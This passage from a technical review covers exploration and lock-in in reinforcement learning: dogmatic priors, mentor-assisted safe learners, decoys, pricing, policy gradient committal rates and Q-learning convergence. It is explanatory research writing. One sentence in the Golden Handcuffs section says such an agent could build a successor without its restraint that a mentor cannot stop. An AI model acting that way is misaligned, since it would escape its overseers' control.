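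Cohen and colleagues give a small example of such an agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to this round never coming. Each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's. At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent instead first tries action 1 in round 100 and gets no reward, its probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stays with action 0 forever, even if action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 in round 101.

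This decision is reasonable given the agent's beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that other beliefs can make such an agent follow almost any policy, however bad. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary prior over all computable environments and pick an arbitrary computable policy. They then add an environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

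The new environment and the ordinary prior have weights in the ratio of 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so experience cannot change their relative weights. If the agent deviates, the new environment gives no reward and the ordinary ones give at most 1, so the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the policy's expected value is above ε, following it is the agent's only optimal action.

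With ε at 0.05, the agent assigns about 95 per cent probability to the penalty. It will stay in a loop from which it expects 0.06 per round, even if leaving would earn 1 per round. It predicts its reward in the loop correctly and, like the greedy learner that never goes back to option A, is wrong only about actions it doesn't take. An agent can be more likely to get stuck in a policy that earns a little reward than in one that earns none, because it has little to lose by leaving when it expects almost nothing from staying.

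Several conditions limit the theorem:

- The policy must be computable.
- Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and there must be finitely many possible actions and observations.
- Later rewards must count for less, so that their total weight is finite.
- The expected value of the policy, according to the ordinary prior, must stay above ε.
- Someone must have chosen the prior to suit that particular policy, or the agent must have been unlucky enough to start with it.

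The last condition makes it hard to say how much the theorem matters in practice. Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic priors as unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. A dogmatic prior doesn't rule out any environment, and with ε at 0.05, every ordinary hypothesis keeps about a twentieth of its original weight.

There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward can learn to predict sequences well whatever its prior, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it. Agents also end up acting optimally if they know they are in a Markov decision process where they can always recover from mistakes, and if they plan further ahead as time passes.

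### An advisor for a finite world

To avoid a fatal action without trying it, an agent must learn about the action from another source. Kosoy gives the learner an advisor who can act in its place. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

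Before each action, the learner checks its remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the learner hands the decision to the advisor and watches what it does. The learner deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. In Kosoy's two-world example, one handover is enough to identify the world, because an advisor who avoids traps acts differently in each.

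The advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability. An advisor who chose at random among the safe actions would qualify, so the learner can end up doing much better than its advisor. For a learner that cares about roughly the next H rounds, Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most as H^(3/4), and the number of handovers roughly as H^(1/4). Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only finite sets of states and actions.

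### A mentor for an infinite world

A learner outside the laboratory may never see exactly the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many states. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. A low average risk isn't enough, because a risk of 0.1 per cent per round leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The paper therefore requires the learner's total extra risk, compared with a mentor's, to go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

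The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new states. Write μ(s, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and m(s) for the mentor's action in s. The assumption of local generalization says that for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′.

Plaut and his co-authors assume that doing what the mentor would do in a similar state is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. They give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the description of the state treated the two spots as very different.

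Even with this assumption, any learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, though the mentor never would. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn by ordinary prediction. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues uses the same assumptions to extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in multichain environments. Its algorithm combines a default learner, which predicts what the mentor would do, with a check for unfamiliar states:

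1. The default learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The algorithm finds the nearest state on its list in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the algorithm asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to the list.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

It also asks in a small random share of rounds, and the default learner trains on these answers.

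The check limits the damage when the default learner is wrong. The algorithm takes a wrong action only if the mentor took the same action in a state within ε of the current one, so under local generalization the extra risk is at most L × ε.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts from a standard prediction algorithm that receives the mentor's action after every round. In the first reduction, the algorithm receives the mentor's action in only about k of the T rounds, chosen at random, so its bound on mistakes grows by a factor of up to T/k. The second adds the familiarity check, which turns each remaining mistake into a small risk. The third shows that an algorithm whose total extra risk is always at most R has regret of at most (T + 1) × R in a Markov decision process. The factor of T + 1 is there because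 one mistake can lose the reward of every remaining round.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret and the number of questions under the recommended settings both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both are sublinear, so the average regret per round and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. But they fall very slowly if n is large, because the mentor's answers have to cover an n-dimensional space. The table shows the rough scale, with all constants and logarithms set to 1.

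| Dimensions | Exponent of T | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Kosoy's bounds avoid this dependence on dimension because a learner with finitely many states can eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The rate is slow, and the algorithm needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody knows how to build. They suggest giving the learner examples in advance, which could considerably reduce the number of questions.

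### What the mentor must know

The mentor must be able to choose an action in any state where the learner might ask. It doesn't have to know which of the other actions are fatal, explain its choice, or even be optimal. But the guarantee in the 2025 paper is only relative to the mentor, so a learner that follows the mentor into Hell has no regret. Kosoy's advisor must avoid every trap, but the learner's reward then approaches the best possible.

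The learner needs some knowledge of its own. Kosoy's method requires the learner's list of hypotheses to include the true environment and the advisor's true behaviour. The method of Plaut and his co-authors requires the learner to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

Their algorithm never uses the reward, only the mentor's answers, so the bound applies to any reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that perfectly captures what people want. As long as the mentor behaves well, a flawed reward can't lead this learner into a policy that scores well but does harm. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever do better than its mentor.

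### Learning to do better than the mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that learns from rewards. It defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. When it doesn't defer, it maximises reward according to its current beliefs. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

In one experiment, a simplified version of Mentee moved around a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but a wrong generalisation can still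 lead it into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this gap by deliberately using the fear behind the dogmatic prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

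Fear alone would keep the agent doing whatever it already does, so mentors also take over at random, with a probability of 10 per cent in round 1,000 and 1 per cent in round 1,000,000. Each takeover lasts long enough to show whether the mentor's policy works well. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats every mentor almost all the time. The number of exceptions in T rounds grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

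They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, is never the first to cause any event that a short enough program can recognise. This includes harmful ways of getting high reward that no mentor has used. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles the L that the proof requires, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious in general. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may also miss achievements beyond its mentors' reach. It could also build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers all computable environments.

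### Caution without a mentor

Some learners cannot ask for help but can safely abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that sees an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

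Standard algorithms begin by trying every option. Liaw and Plaut prove that a single such trial can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. If every input is very unfamiliar, even a cautious learner can't safely find out whether a policy works, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar inputs and divides the space inside into small cells. It follows the policy in each cell until results there show that the policy is harmful, and it always abstains outside the boundary. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's regret is sublinear, though the rate again gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

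The guarantee doesn't cover traps. Every loss in this model is finite and can be made up over a long enough run, but the loss from entering Hell can never be made up. The algorithm also allows some lock-in, because it never learns whether the policy would have worked outside the boundary. The boundary's radius is only the natural logarithm of the planned number of rounds, so extending the run from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it.

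## Learning rules that stop exploring too soon

A learner can get stuck in a bad policy even without a trap, because its learning rule can stop it from taking the actions that would correct its beliefs. This happens in the problems below, although the learner can reverse any choice it makes and a single mistake does little harm.

### Decoys

Unlike the greedy learner in the two-option problem, real learners often know something about how their options are related. For example, a shop knows that fewer people buy when it raises a price, so it can use sales at one price to learn about sales at another. Slivkins and colleagues work out when such knowledge can replace exploration.

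Their learner has a finite list of possible reward functions, each of which assigns an expected reward to every action. One of them is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round, it finds the function with the smallest total squared error on its data so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that function.

Write f* for the true function and a* for the best action. A decoy is another function g on the list whose own best action b satisfies

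g(b) = f*(b) < f*(a*).

A learner that believes the decoy takes action b and gets the average reward it expects. The rewards never contradict its belief, although a* would earn more. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if it has no decoys. In such a problem, knowing an inferior action's exact expected reward is enough to tell that the action is inferior.

In the two-option problem, the true success probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. If the learner considers every pair of probabilities possible, then 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B is a decoy, because it makes B the better option and predicts B's results correctly. If the learner instead knows that the two probabilities add up to 1.2, there is no decoy. Once B's average settles near 0.5, the learner infers that A's probability is about 0.7 and switches to A, even if its only trial of A was a failure.

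A greedy learner provably succeeds in every self-identifiable problem and can fail in all others. Its regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds when there is no decoy, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy, a learner that starts with one observation of each action has a positive probability of taking the decoy's best action in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

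Both halves of the proof use a gap Γ, the smallest nonzero difference between a given function's prediction for an action and another listed function's prediction for the same action. Suppose there is no decoy and the learner has taken an inferior action many times (roughly K/Γ² times for K actions, ignoring logarithms). The action's average observed reward is then very likely within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any function that predicts a different reward for this action is off by at least Γ and fits the data worse than the true function, so the learner won't choose it. The function it chooses must therefore be right about this action. Without decoys, every such function ranks some other action higher, so the learner stops taking the inferior one.

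If there is a decoy, two events are enough to keep the learner following it. The learner's single observation of every action other than b must fall within Γ/2 of the decoy's prediction, and its running average for b must stay within Γ/2 of the true value in every round. The decoy then fits the data best throughout. The two events are independent because they concern different actions, and each has a positive probability.

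The probability of permanent lock-in is therefore at least e^(−cK/Γ²), where c is a constant. With two actions and a gap of 0.1, this lower bound is e^(−200c), which is tiny. It is low partly because the proof requires the running average to be accurate from the start, when averages vary most. The actual risk can be far higher, and in the two-option problem it is at least 21 per cent.

The positive half of the theorem gives little reason to prefer greedy learning, because any learner succeeds in a self-identifiable problem if it drops an action once it is confident of the action's reward and can tell from this that the action is inferior.

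Few problems are that easy. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all instances of three widely studied classes:

- linear problems, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features
- Lipschitz problems, in which similar actions have similar rewards
- polynomial problems, in which the reward is a polynomial function of a single number

To see how a learner can get stuck in a linear problem, suppose a shop chooses two settings for an email, each either +1 or −1, and the reward is 0.3 times the first setting plus 0.1 times the second. The best email is (+1, +1), with a reward of 0.4. A shop that always sends (+1, −1) earns 0.2 and learns only that the first weight minus the second is 0.2. Weights of 0.1 and −0.1 fit this result as well as the true weights do, but they would make (+1, −1) the best email.

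Variety in the situations can keep a learner from getting stuck. If the features of the available actions change from one customer to the next, even a fixed policy gives the learner several different equations, which it can solve for the weights. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy learner then succeeds in linear problems, even if the features vary only slightly. If they vary in too few directions, decoys can return. In Lipschitz problems, variety doesn't help, because observing one action gives no precise information about actions far from it.

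The theorem extends to reinforcement learning with multi-step episodes. In this setting, a decoy is a false model of the environment that predicts everything the learner sees while following the policy that is best under that model.

### Prices that teach the seller nothing

Pricing is the classic practical example. Suppose the share of visitors who buy a product is 1 − p/20 at a price of p dollars. The best price is $10, at which half of the visitors buy and the shop earns $5 per visitor. Suppose the shop instead charges $15 because it believes the share is 0.5 − p/60. Both formulas give a share of one quarter at $15, so the shop's sales don't reveal its mistake. It earns $3.75 per visitor and calculates that a price of $10 would bring in only $3.33, so it never tries the lower price. A similar false belief could keep the shop at any price between $10 and $20.

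In *Learning to bid and bundle*, Mohammadi (2026) traces the study of such incomplete learning to Rothschild (1974), who showed that a seller can stop learning before it finds the truth, even if it experiments optimally. Harrison and colleagues (2012), den Boer and Zwart (2014), and Keskin and Zeevi (2014) found that sellers that simply act on their current estimates also stop learning too early. The usual remedy is to make the seller try prices other than the one that looks best.

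Sometimes a seller's circumstances make it vary its prices even when it isn't trying to explore. Den Boer and Zwart showed in 2015 that a seller with limited stock and repeated selling seasons needs only a slight change to its pricing rule to keep learning, because the best price changes as the stock runs down. The changing stock helps the seller learn, as the changing customers do in the linear problems.

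### A zero bid

Mohammadi's own example is a simulated online florist that sells bouquets over repeated seasons of 20 periods, with 15 bouquets per season. In each period, it can bid for ad clicks from a search engine. If it doesn't bid, it still has a 30 per cent chance of a click from the ordinary search results, so it keeps selling but learns nothing about how many clicks a bid would bring.

In one experiment, bidding is highly profitable, and a fully informed florist would earn about $826 per season. But the learner starts out 98 per cent sure that clicks hardly respond to any bid it can afford. Mohammadi compares a planner that acts on its average belief with two learners that, like Kosoy's, sample a hypothesis from their beliefs and act on it. Each ran 200 times, for 1,000 seasons per run.

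| Learner | Average season of first bid | Average loss over 1,000 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its average belief | Never | $464,900 |
| Samples once per season | 50.9 | $23,210 |
| Samples once per period | 2.9 | $2,004 |

The planner never bid in any run. Its average belief implied that bidding was unprofitable, and without bids, that belief could not change. A learner that samples hypotheses bids as soon as it draws one under which bidding is profitable, which has a probability of 0.02 per draw. The expected wait is 50 seasons with one draw per season and 1/(1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 3 seasons, with 20 draws per season. A learner that gave such hypotheses zero probability would never bid.

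Mohammadi chose this starting belief to produce the trap, and the simulation used no retailer's data. With an even starting belief in a strong market, the planner lost $11 over 500 seasons, while the learner that sampled every period lost $25. The planner's plans already included bids, so it kept learning without paying for deliberate exploration.

A learner that keeps exploring can still go wrong if it misreads the results. In another experiment, the florist varied its discount, and patient customers waited for a better one. The learner recorded them as not wanting to buy. With very patient customers in a weak market, the probability it assigned to the true state of the market fell to zero after 300 seasons, even though it sampled throughout. It ended up earning 69 per cent of what a fully informed florist could earn from customers who never wait. A learner that held its discount constant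 within each season gave customers no reason to wait and earned 94 per cent.

### Two policy gradients

A greedy learner always picks the action it currently estimates to be best. Policy gradient methods give every action some probability, so they seem to explore without the separate exploration rule that value-based methods such as Q-learning need. Whether they explore enough depends on how fast the probabilities of the less likely actions shrink.

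In the simplest case, the learner keeps one weight θ(a) for each action and turns the weights into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Suppose the learner draws action a and receives a reward of R. With a learning rate of η, the softmax policy gradient makes these changes:

- θ(a) rises by η × (1 − π(a)) × R.
- The weight of every other action b falls by η × π(b) × R.

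When a policy gives one action nearly all the probability, even large changes in the weights barely affect the probabilities. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by taking larger steps. After action a earns reward R, it adds η × R / π(a) to that action's weight, θ(a), and doesn't change the other weights. Here η is the step size and π(a) is the probability of choosing a. EXP3 also divides by π(a), which is called importance weighting, but unlike the natural policy gradient, it keeps every probability above a fixed minimum.

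Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, show that which of these two rules is better depends on which rewards the learner can see. For example, a learner might choose between two actions with fixed rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, starting with equal probabilities and using a learning rate of 1. If it could see both rewards in every round, 50 natural updates would cut the worse action's probability to about 0.005 per cent, but 50 softmax updates would cut it only to about 6 per cent.

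In practice, a learner sees only the reward of the action it draws. Suppose it draws the worse action every time. Under the natural gradient, the first draw raises that action's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises its probability to 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or 0.83. The second draw adds 0.8/0.83 = 0.96 to the weight, which raises the probability to 0.93. The table compares the two rules.

| Draws of the worse action so far | Its probability, natural gradient | Its probability, softmax gradient |
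|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The chance that a natural-gradient learner never tries the better action is the infinite product of the probabilities in its column: 0.50 × 0.83 × 0.93 × 0.97 × … ≈ 0.36. The same calculation gives about a 41 per cent chance that it never tries the worse one. In more than three quarters of runs, the learner therefore never compares the two actions, and which one it keeps is a matter of chance.

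With the softmax gradient, the chance that the learner has not yet tried the better action goes to zero as the number of draws grows. It is about 13 per cent after 10 draws, 3 per cent after 100 and 0.7 per cent after 1,000.

### How fast a learner can safely commit

Mei and colleagues define a committal rate to measure this difference. Suppose a learner draws the same action in every round. Its committal rate for that action is the largest power α for which the combined probability of all other actions at round t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. The rate is 1 for the softmax gradient and infinite for the natural gradient, because the natural gradient makes the other probabilities shrink exponentially.

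They prove that a learner can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. The chance of drawing an inferior action forever is the product of its probabilities in all rounds, which is above zero only if the other actions' probabilities add up to a finite total over all rounds. If those probabilities shrink roughly as 1/t^α, where α is the committal rate, their total is finite when α is above 1 but grows without limit when α is 1.

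A low committal rate alone does not ensure that a learner improves, since a learner that never changes its weights has a committal rate of zero.

To converge quickly on the best action, a learner must commit to it quickly, but a learner that cannot yet tell which action is best will commit just as quickly to a wrong one. Mei and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that if such a learner is certain to reach the best action, it has no chance of converging faster than 1/t.

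Outside knowledge removes the conflict. If the designer of the learner in the example knew that only the better action gives a reward above 0.9, they could subtract 0.9 from each reward. Drawing the worse action would then lower its probability, and the learner could converge quickly and with certainty. But setting this threshold requires knowing roughly what the best action's reward is.

The theory may explain why TRPO and PPO, two of the most widely used algorithms, give results that vary a great deal with the random numbers at the start of training. Both build on the natural gradient, and Mei and colleagues argue that this variation is an unavoidable consequence of fast convergence. However, their model is much simpler than these algorithms. It assumes that each action always gives the same reward, and it leaves out PPO's limits on the size of each update.

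### Several independent runs

Keeping the best of several independent runs, which helped in the two-option problem, also makes up for the unreliability of a fast learning rule. Mei and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed to get the failure probability below δ grows only as log(1/δ). In the example, at least 41 per cent of natural gradient runs draw the better action every time and so succeed. The probability that ten independent runs all fail is therefore at most 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

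Independent runs work well in a simulator, but a system that has learned from its users for years has only one history. To get the same protection, its developers would have to start several new learners from scratch.

### Why the softmax gradient keeps exploring

A committal rate of 1 meets the necessary condition for certain success, but that isn't enough to prove it, especially when rewards are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that the softmax gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 if its learning rate is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* proved the same for any constant learning rate. In the four-option test problem described earlier, the older proof requires a learning rate below about 0.00007, while the newer one covers the rates of 1 to 1,000 that the simulations used.

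The newer proof first shows that the learner can't keep drawing only one action forever. If it did so from some round onwards, it would draw every other action only finitely often, so with probability 1 the probabilities of those other actions would add up to a finite total over all rounds. Under the softmax rule, the weight of an action the learner doesn't draw changes in proportion to that action's own probability, so these weights could move only a finite distance. The weight of the repeated action a changes in proportion to 1 − π(a), which is the sum of the other probabilities, so it too could move only a finite distance. But if all the weights stay within finite limits, every action's probability stays above some positive minimum, and the learner must draw each action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

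The other actions never lose probability fast enough to disappear, mainly because of the factor 1 − π(a). This factor shrinks as the learner becomes more certain of an action, so each further draw of that action changes the weights less. The natural gradient cancels this effect.

The learner can't alternate forever between two inferior actions. If it did, the worst action it kept drawing would earn less than the policy's average, so that action's weight would tend to fall, and the ratio of its probability to the best action's would stay bounded. But if the learner drew that action infinitely often and the best action only finitely often, the ratio would have to be unbounded. The learner must therefore keep drawing the best action. A similar argument then rules out the inferior actions one at a time, starting with the worst.

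The proof needs a strict ranking of actions, so it assumes that no two have the same average reward. The paper conjectures that the result also holds with ties. The proof covers only problems with a single state and a separate weight for each action.

### How long "eventually" can be

Even when escape is certain, the time it takes depends heavily on the learning rate. With the earlier rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 and a learning rate of 100, the softmax learner draws the worse action first in half of all runs. That action's weight then rises by 40 and the other's falls by 40, so the better action has a probability of e^(−80), or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The learner will eventually try the better action with probability 1, but this takes more than 10³⁴ draws on average.

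Researchers call such a long period without progress a plateau. Plateaus occur even if the learner sees every reward. In the same problem with a learning rate of 1, if the better action has a small probability p, the learner needs about 2.5/p updates to raise that probability to one half. That is 2,500 updates if p is one in a thousand and 2.5 million if p is one in a million. A policy that concentrates on one action in this way has low entropy. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across actions, and researchers also track it when they train language models by reinforcement.

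High learning rates help once the learner has found the best action. In the simulations in *Small steps no more*, the runs that found it came far closer to the optimum at a rate of 1,000 than at a rate of 1. The paper suggests that starting with a low rate and raising it over time might work best.

### States the learner no longer visits

In an environment with several states, a learner can also stop visiting the states where it would do better. Bhandari and Russo (2019) illustrate this with a row of states in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*. The learner starts at the left end and can move left or right in each round. It receives a penalty of 1 per round at the left end, 2 in any of the middle states and 0 at the right end. The learner can always move back, so the environment has no traps.

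With ten states, always moving right incurs a total penalty of 17 before the learner reaches the right end, and none after that. Always moving left keeps the learner at the left end, with a penalty of 1 per round. Moving right is therefore better over any run of more than 17 rounds, if later penalties are not discounted.

A policy gradient learner that always moves left will never change. The gradient for each state is the share of time the learner spends there, multiplied by the difference in cost between moving right and moving left. That share is zero for every state except the first. Moving right once from the first state takes the learner to a higher-cost state, and its current policy then moves it straight back. No small change to the policy reduces the cost, so the policy is a local optimum.

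A learner that moves at random some of the time has a nonzero gradient, but the gradient may be extremely small. If the learner moves right a third of the time and starts from the second of 10 states, it reaches the right end before returning to the left end once in 511 attempts. With 30 states, it succeeds about once in 537 million.

Exploring starts help because they begin some episodes near the right end, where the learner can find out that the right end is free. Environment resets that always return the learner to the left end don't help. Bhandari and Russo prove that a policy gradient has no bad local optima if episodes can begin in every state and the policy can choose freely in each one. Learning can still be slow, as it is in the worst-case environment of Li and colleagues, which has such starts. Exploring starts require environment resets, which are seldom available in deployment.

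### Policies that must treat different states alike

The freedom to choose separately in each state is a strong assumption. A learner may not be able to tell some states apart, or its designer may have grouped them to save computation. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) analyses an example from Bhandari and Russo with two states, left and right. The penalty per round is 1 for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and 2 for moving between them. The policy must go right with the same probability θ in both states. Each round's penalty counts 0.8 times as much as the previous round's, and 60 per cent of episodes begin on the left.

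The total expected cost works out at

5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

The cost is 1.2 for always going right (θ = 1) and 5.4 for always going left (θ = 0). As θ increases from 0 to 1, the cost rises until θ reaches 0.325 and then falls. A learner that starts below 0.325 therefore drifts towards always going left, even though the best policy is available to it and it begins episodes in both states. A lack of exploration doesn't explain the failure, since a learner with θ at 0.2 still goes right in a fifth of all rounds.

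DeWeese and Qu attribute the problem to the gradient, which measures only the effect of changing one action while the policy stays the same afterwards. Close to θ = 0, going right once from the left state has a cost of 2, and coming back adds another 2. The total cost is 6.8, compared with 5 for staying. Going right lowers the total cost only if the learner does it several times in a row. But the chance of two such moves is θ², which is negligible when θ is small, so these sequences have almost no effect on the gradient.

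Their remedy is to draw a fixed policy, such as "always right", and follow it for k steps before drawing again. Starting on the left, going right for k steps and then returning to the old policy has a cost of 2 + 6 × 0.8^k, which is 6.8 for one step and about 4.5 for four, so going right comes out better when k = 4. They prove that the shortfall against the best fixed policy of the permitted kind shrinks exponentially as k grows. The method also escapes local optima caused by poor exploration, such as the one in the row of states.

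Bhandari and Russo identify a condition under which a restricted policy causes no such problem. Improving any permitted policy must produce another permitted policy, where improving means choosing, in each state, the action that is best if the old policy takes over afterwards. The two-state example fails this condition because the improvement on "always left" is to stay put in both states, which requires a different action in each.

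### Actions that share weights

Shared weights can also leave a learner permanently stuck in a bad policy when there is only one state. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that have one weight per action feature instead of one per action. Its examples give the learner exact gradients, so noise and bad luck don't cause the failure.

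One example has three actions with rewards of 12, 8 and 4. Their features are (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). The learner scores each action by multiplying its features by their weights and adding the results, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weights start at −3 and −1.2, which puts almost all the probability on the worst action. The learner can improve most easily by raising the second weight, which shifts it to the middle action. The best action has a 0 for that feature, so it falls further behind. Its probability then shrinks roughly as t^(−5/4), where t is training time, and the remaining updates towards it add up to almost nothing, so the learner stays with a reward of 8.

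In this example, 1.5 times the first feature plus the second gives the exact rewards of 12, 8 and 4, so a learner can get stuck even when its model can represent the rewards exactly. In another of the paper's examples, no weighting of the features comes close to the rewards, yet the learner reaches the best action from every starting point.

Lin and colleagues identify a key requirement, which is that some weighting of the features must rank the actions in the same order as their rewards. This requirement isn't sufficient, because the failing example also meets it. They prove that the softmax gradient reaches the best action at any constant learning rate, even when rewards are noisy, if the features meet further conditions and there are again no ties.

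## Value learning with exploration and restarts

Unlike a policy gradient learner, a value learner estimates each action's return (the total reward from that action onwards) and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Later rewards again count for less, shrinking by a discount factor γ per round. Most value learners explore by choosing a random action in a fixed share ε of rounds, which is called ε-greedy exploration.

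### The guarantee for Q-learning

The best-known method of this kind is Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. In its simplest form, called tabular, the learner keeps a separate number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Suppose that action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give the update as

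Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the step size. If γ is 0.9, the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next state is 4, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A step size of 0.1 then moves the estimate from 2 to 2.26.

The table converges with probability 1 to the true returns under the best policy if the learner takes every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum lets the learner correct an error of any size, and the finite sum of squares ensures that the noise averages out.

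The proof works because the target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever action the learner takes there. If every entry in the table is within E of its true value, every target is on average within γ × E of the true value. Updates therefore shrink the largest error in the table, whichever policy the learner follows.

The greedy learner that stays with option B violates the first condition because it tries option A only once. An ε-greedy learner with a fixed ε satisfies this condition in a communicating environment, which has no traps. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) make a similar assumption in their proof of the guarantee.

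The guarantee again gives no useful time limit. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that, without noise, the largest error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−p(1−γ)t), where p is the smallest share of rounds spent on any state-action pair and t is the sum of the step sizes so far. With p at 0.01, γ at 0.9 and a step size of 1/n in round n, this bound only guarantees that the error halves within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds. Real learners can be far faster, especially with larger steps.

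### Exploring starts

Q-learning relies on its own estimate of the next state. Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode ends and use the return the learner actually received. The simplest one, Monte Carlo with exploring starts, repeats four steps:

1. Find the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.
2. Draw a starting state and a first action at random, giving every pair at least some fixed minimum probability.
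3. Follow the greedy policy until the episode ends.
4. Move the estimate for the starting pair towards the return. The "first-visit" version also updates every other pair in the episode, using the return from its first appearance. The "initial-visit" version updates only the starting pair.

Value learning with exploration and restarts is a demanding test of the idea that these two features free a learner from a bad policy. The environment resets after every episode, every state can be reached, and the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton wrote in 1999 that it was hard to imagine a simpler method or one more likely to converge, but nobody could prove that it always converges.

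The minimum probability has to stay fixed. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) gives an example in which the chance of starting from some state-action pair is 1/4 in the first episode, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. There is then a 50 per cent chance that no episode ever starts there. The paper also proves that a learner with exploring starts cannot keep a single bad policy forever. If it did, its estimates would converge to the true returns under that policy. Some action would then have a higher estimate than the policy's own choice, and the learner would switch.

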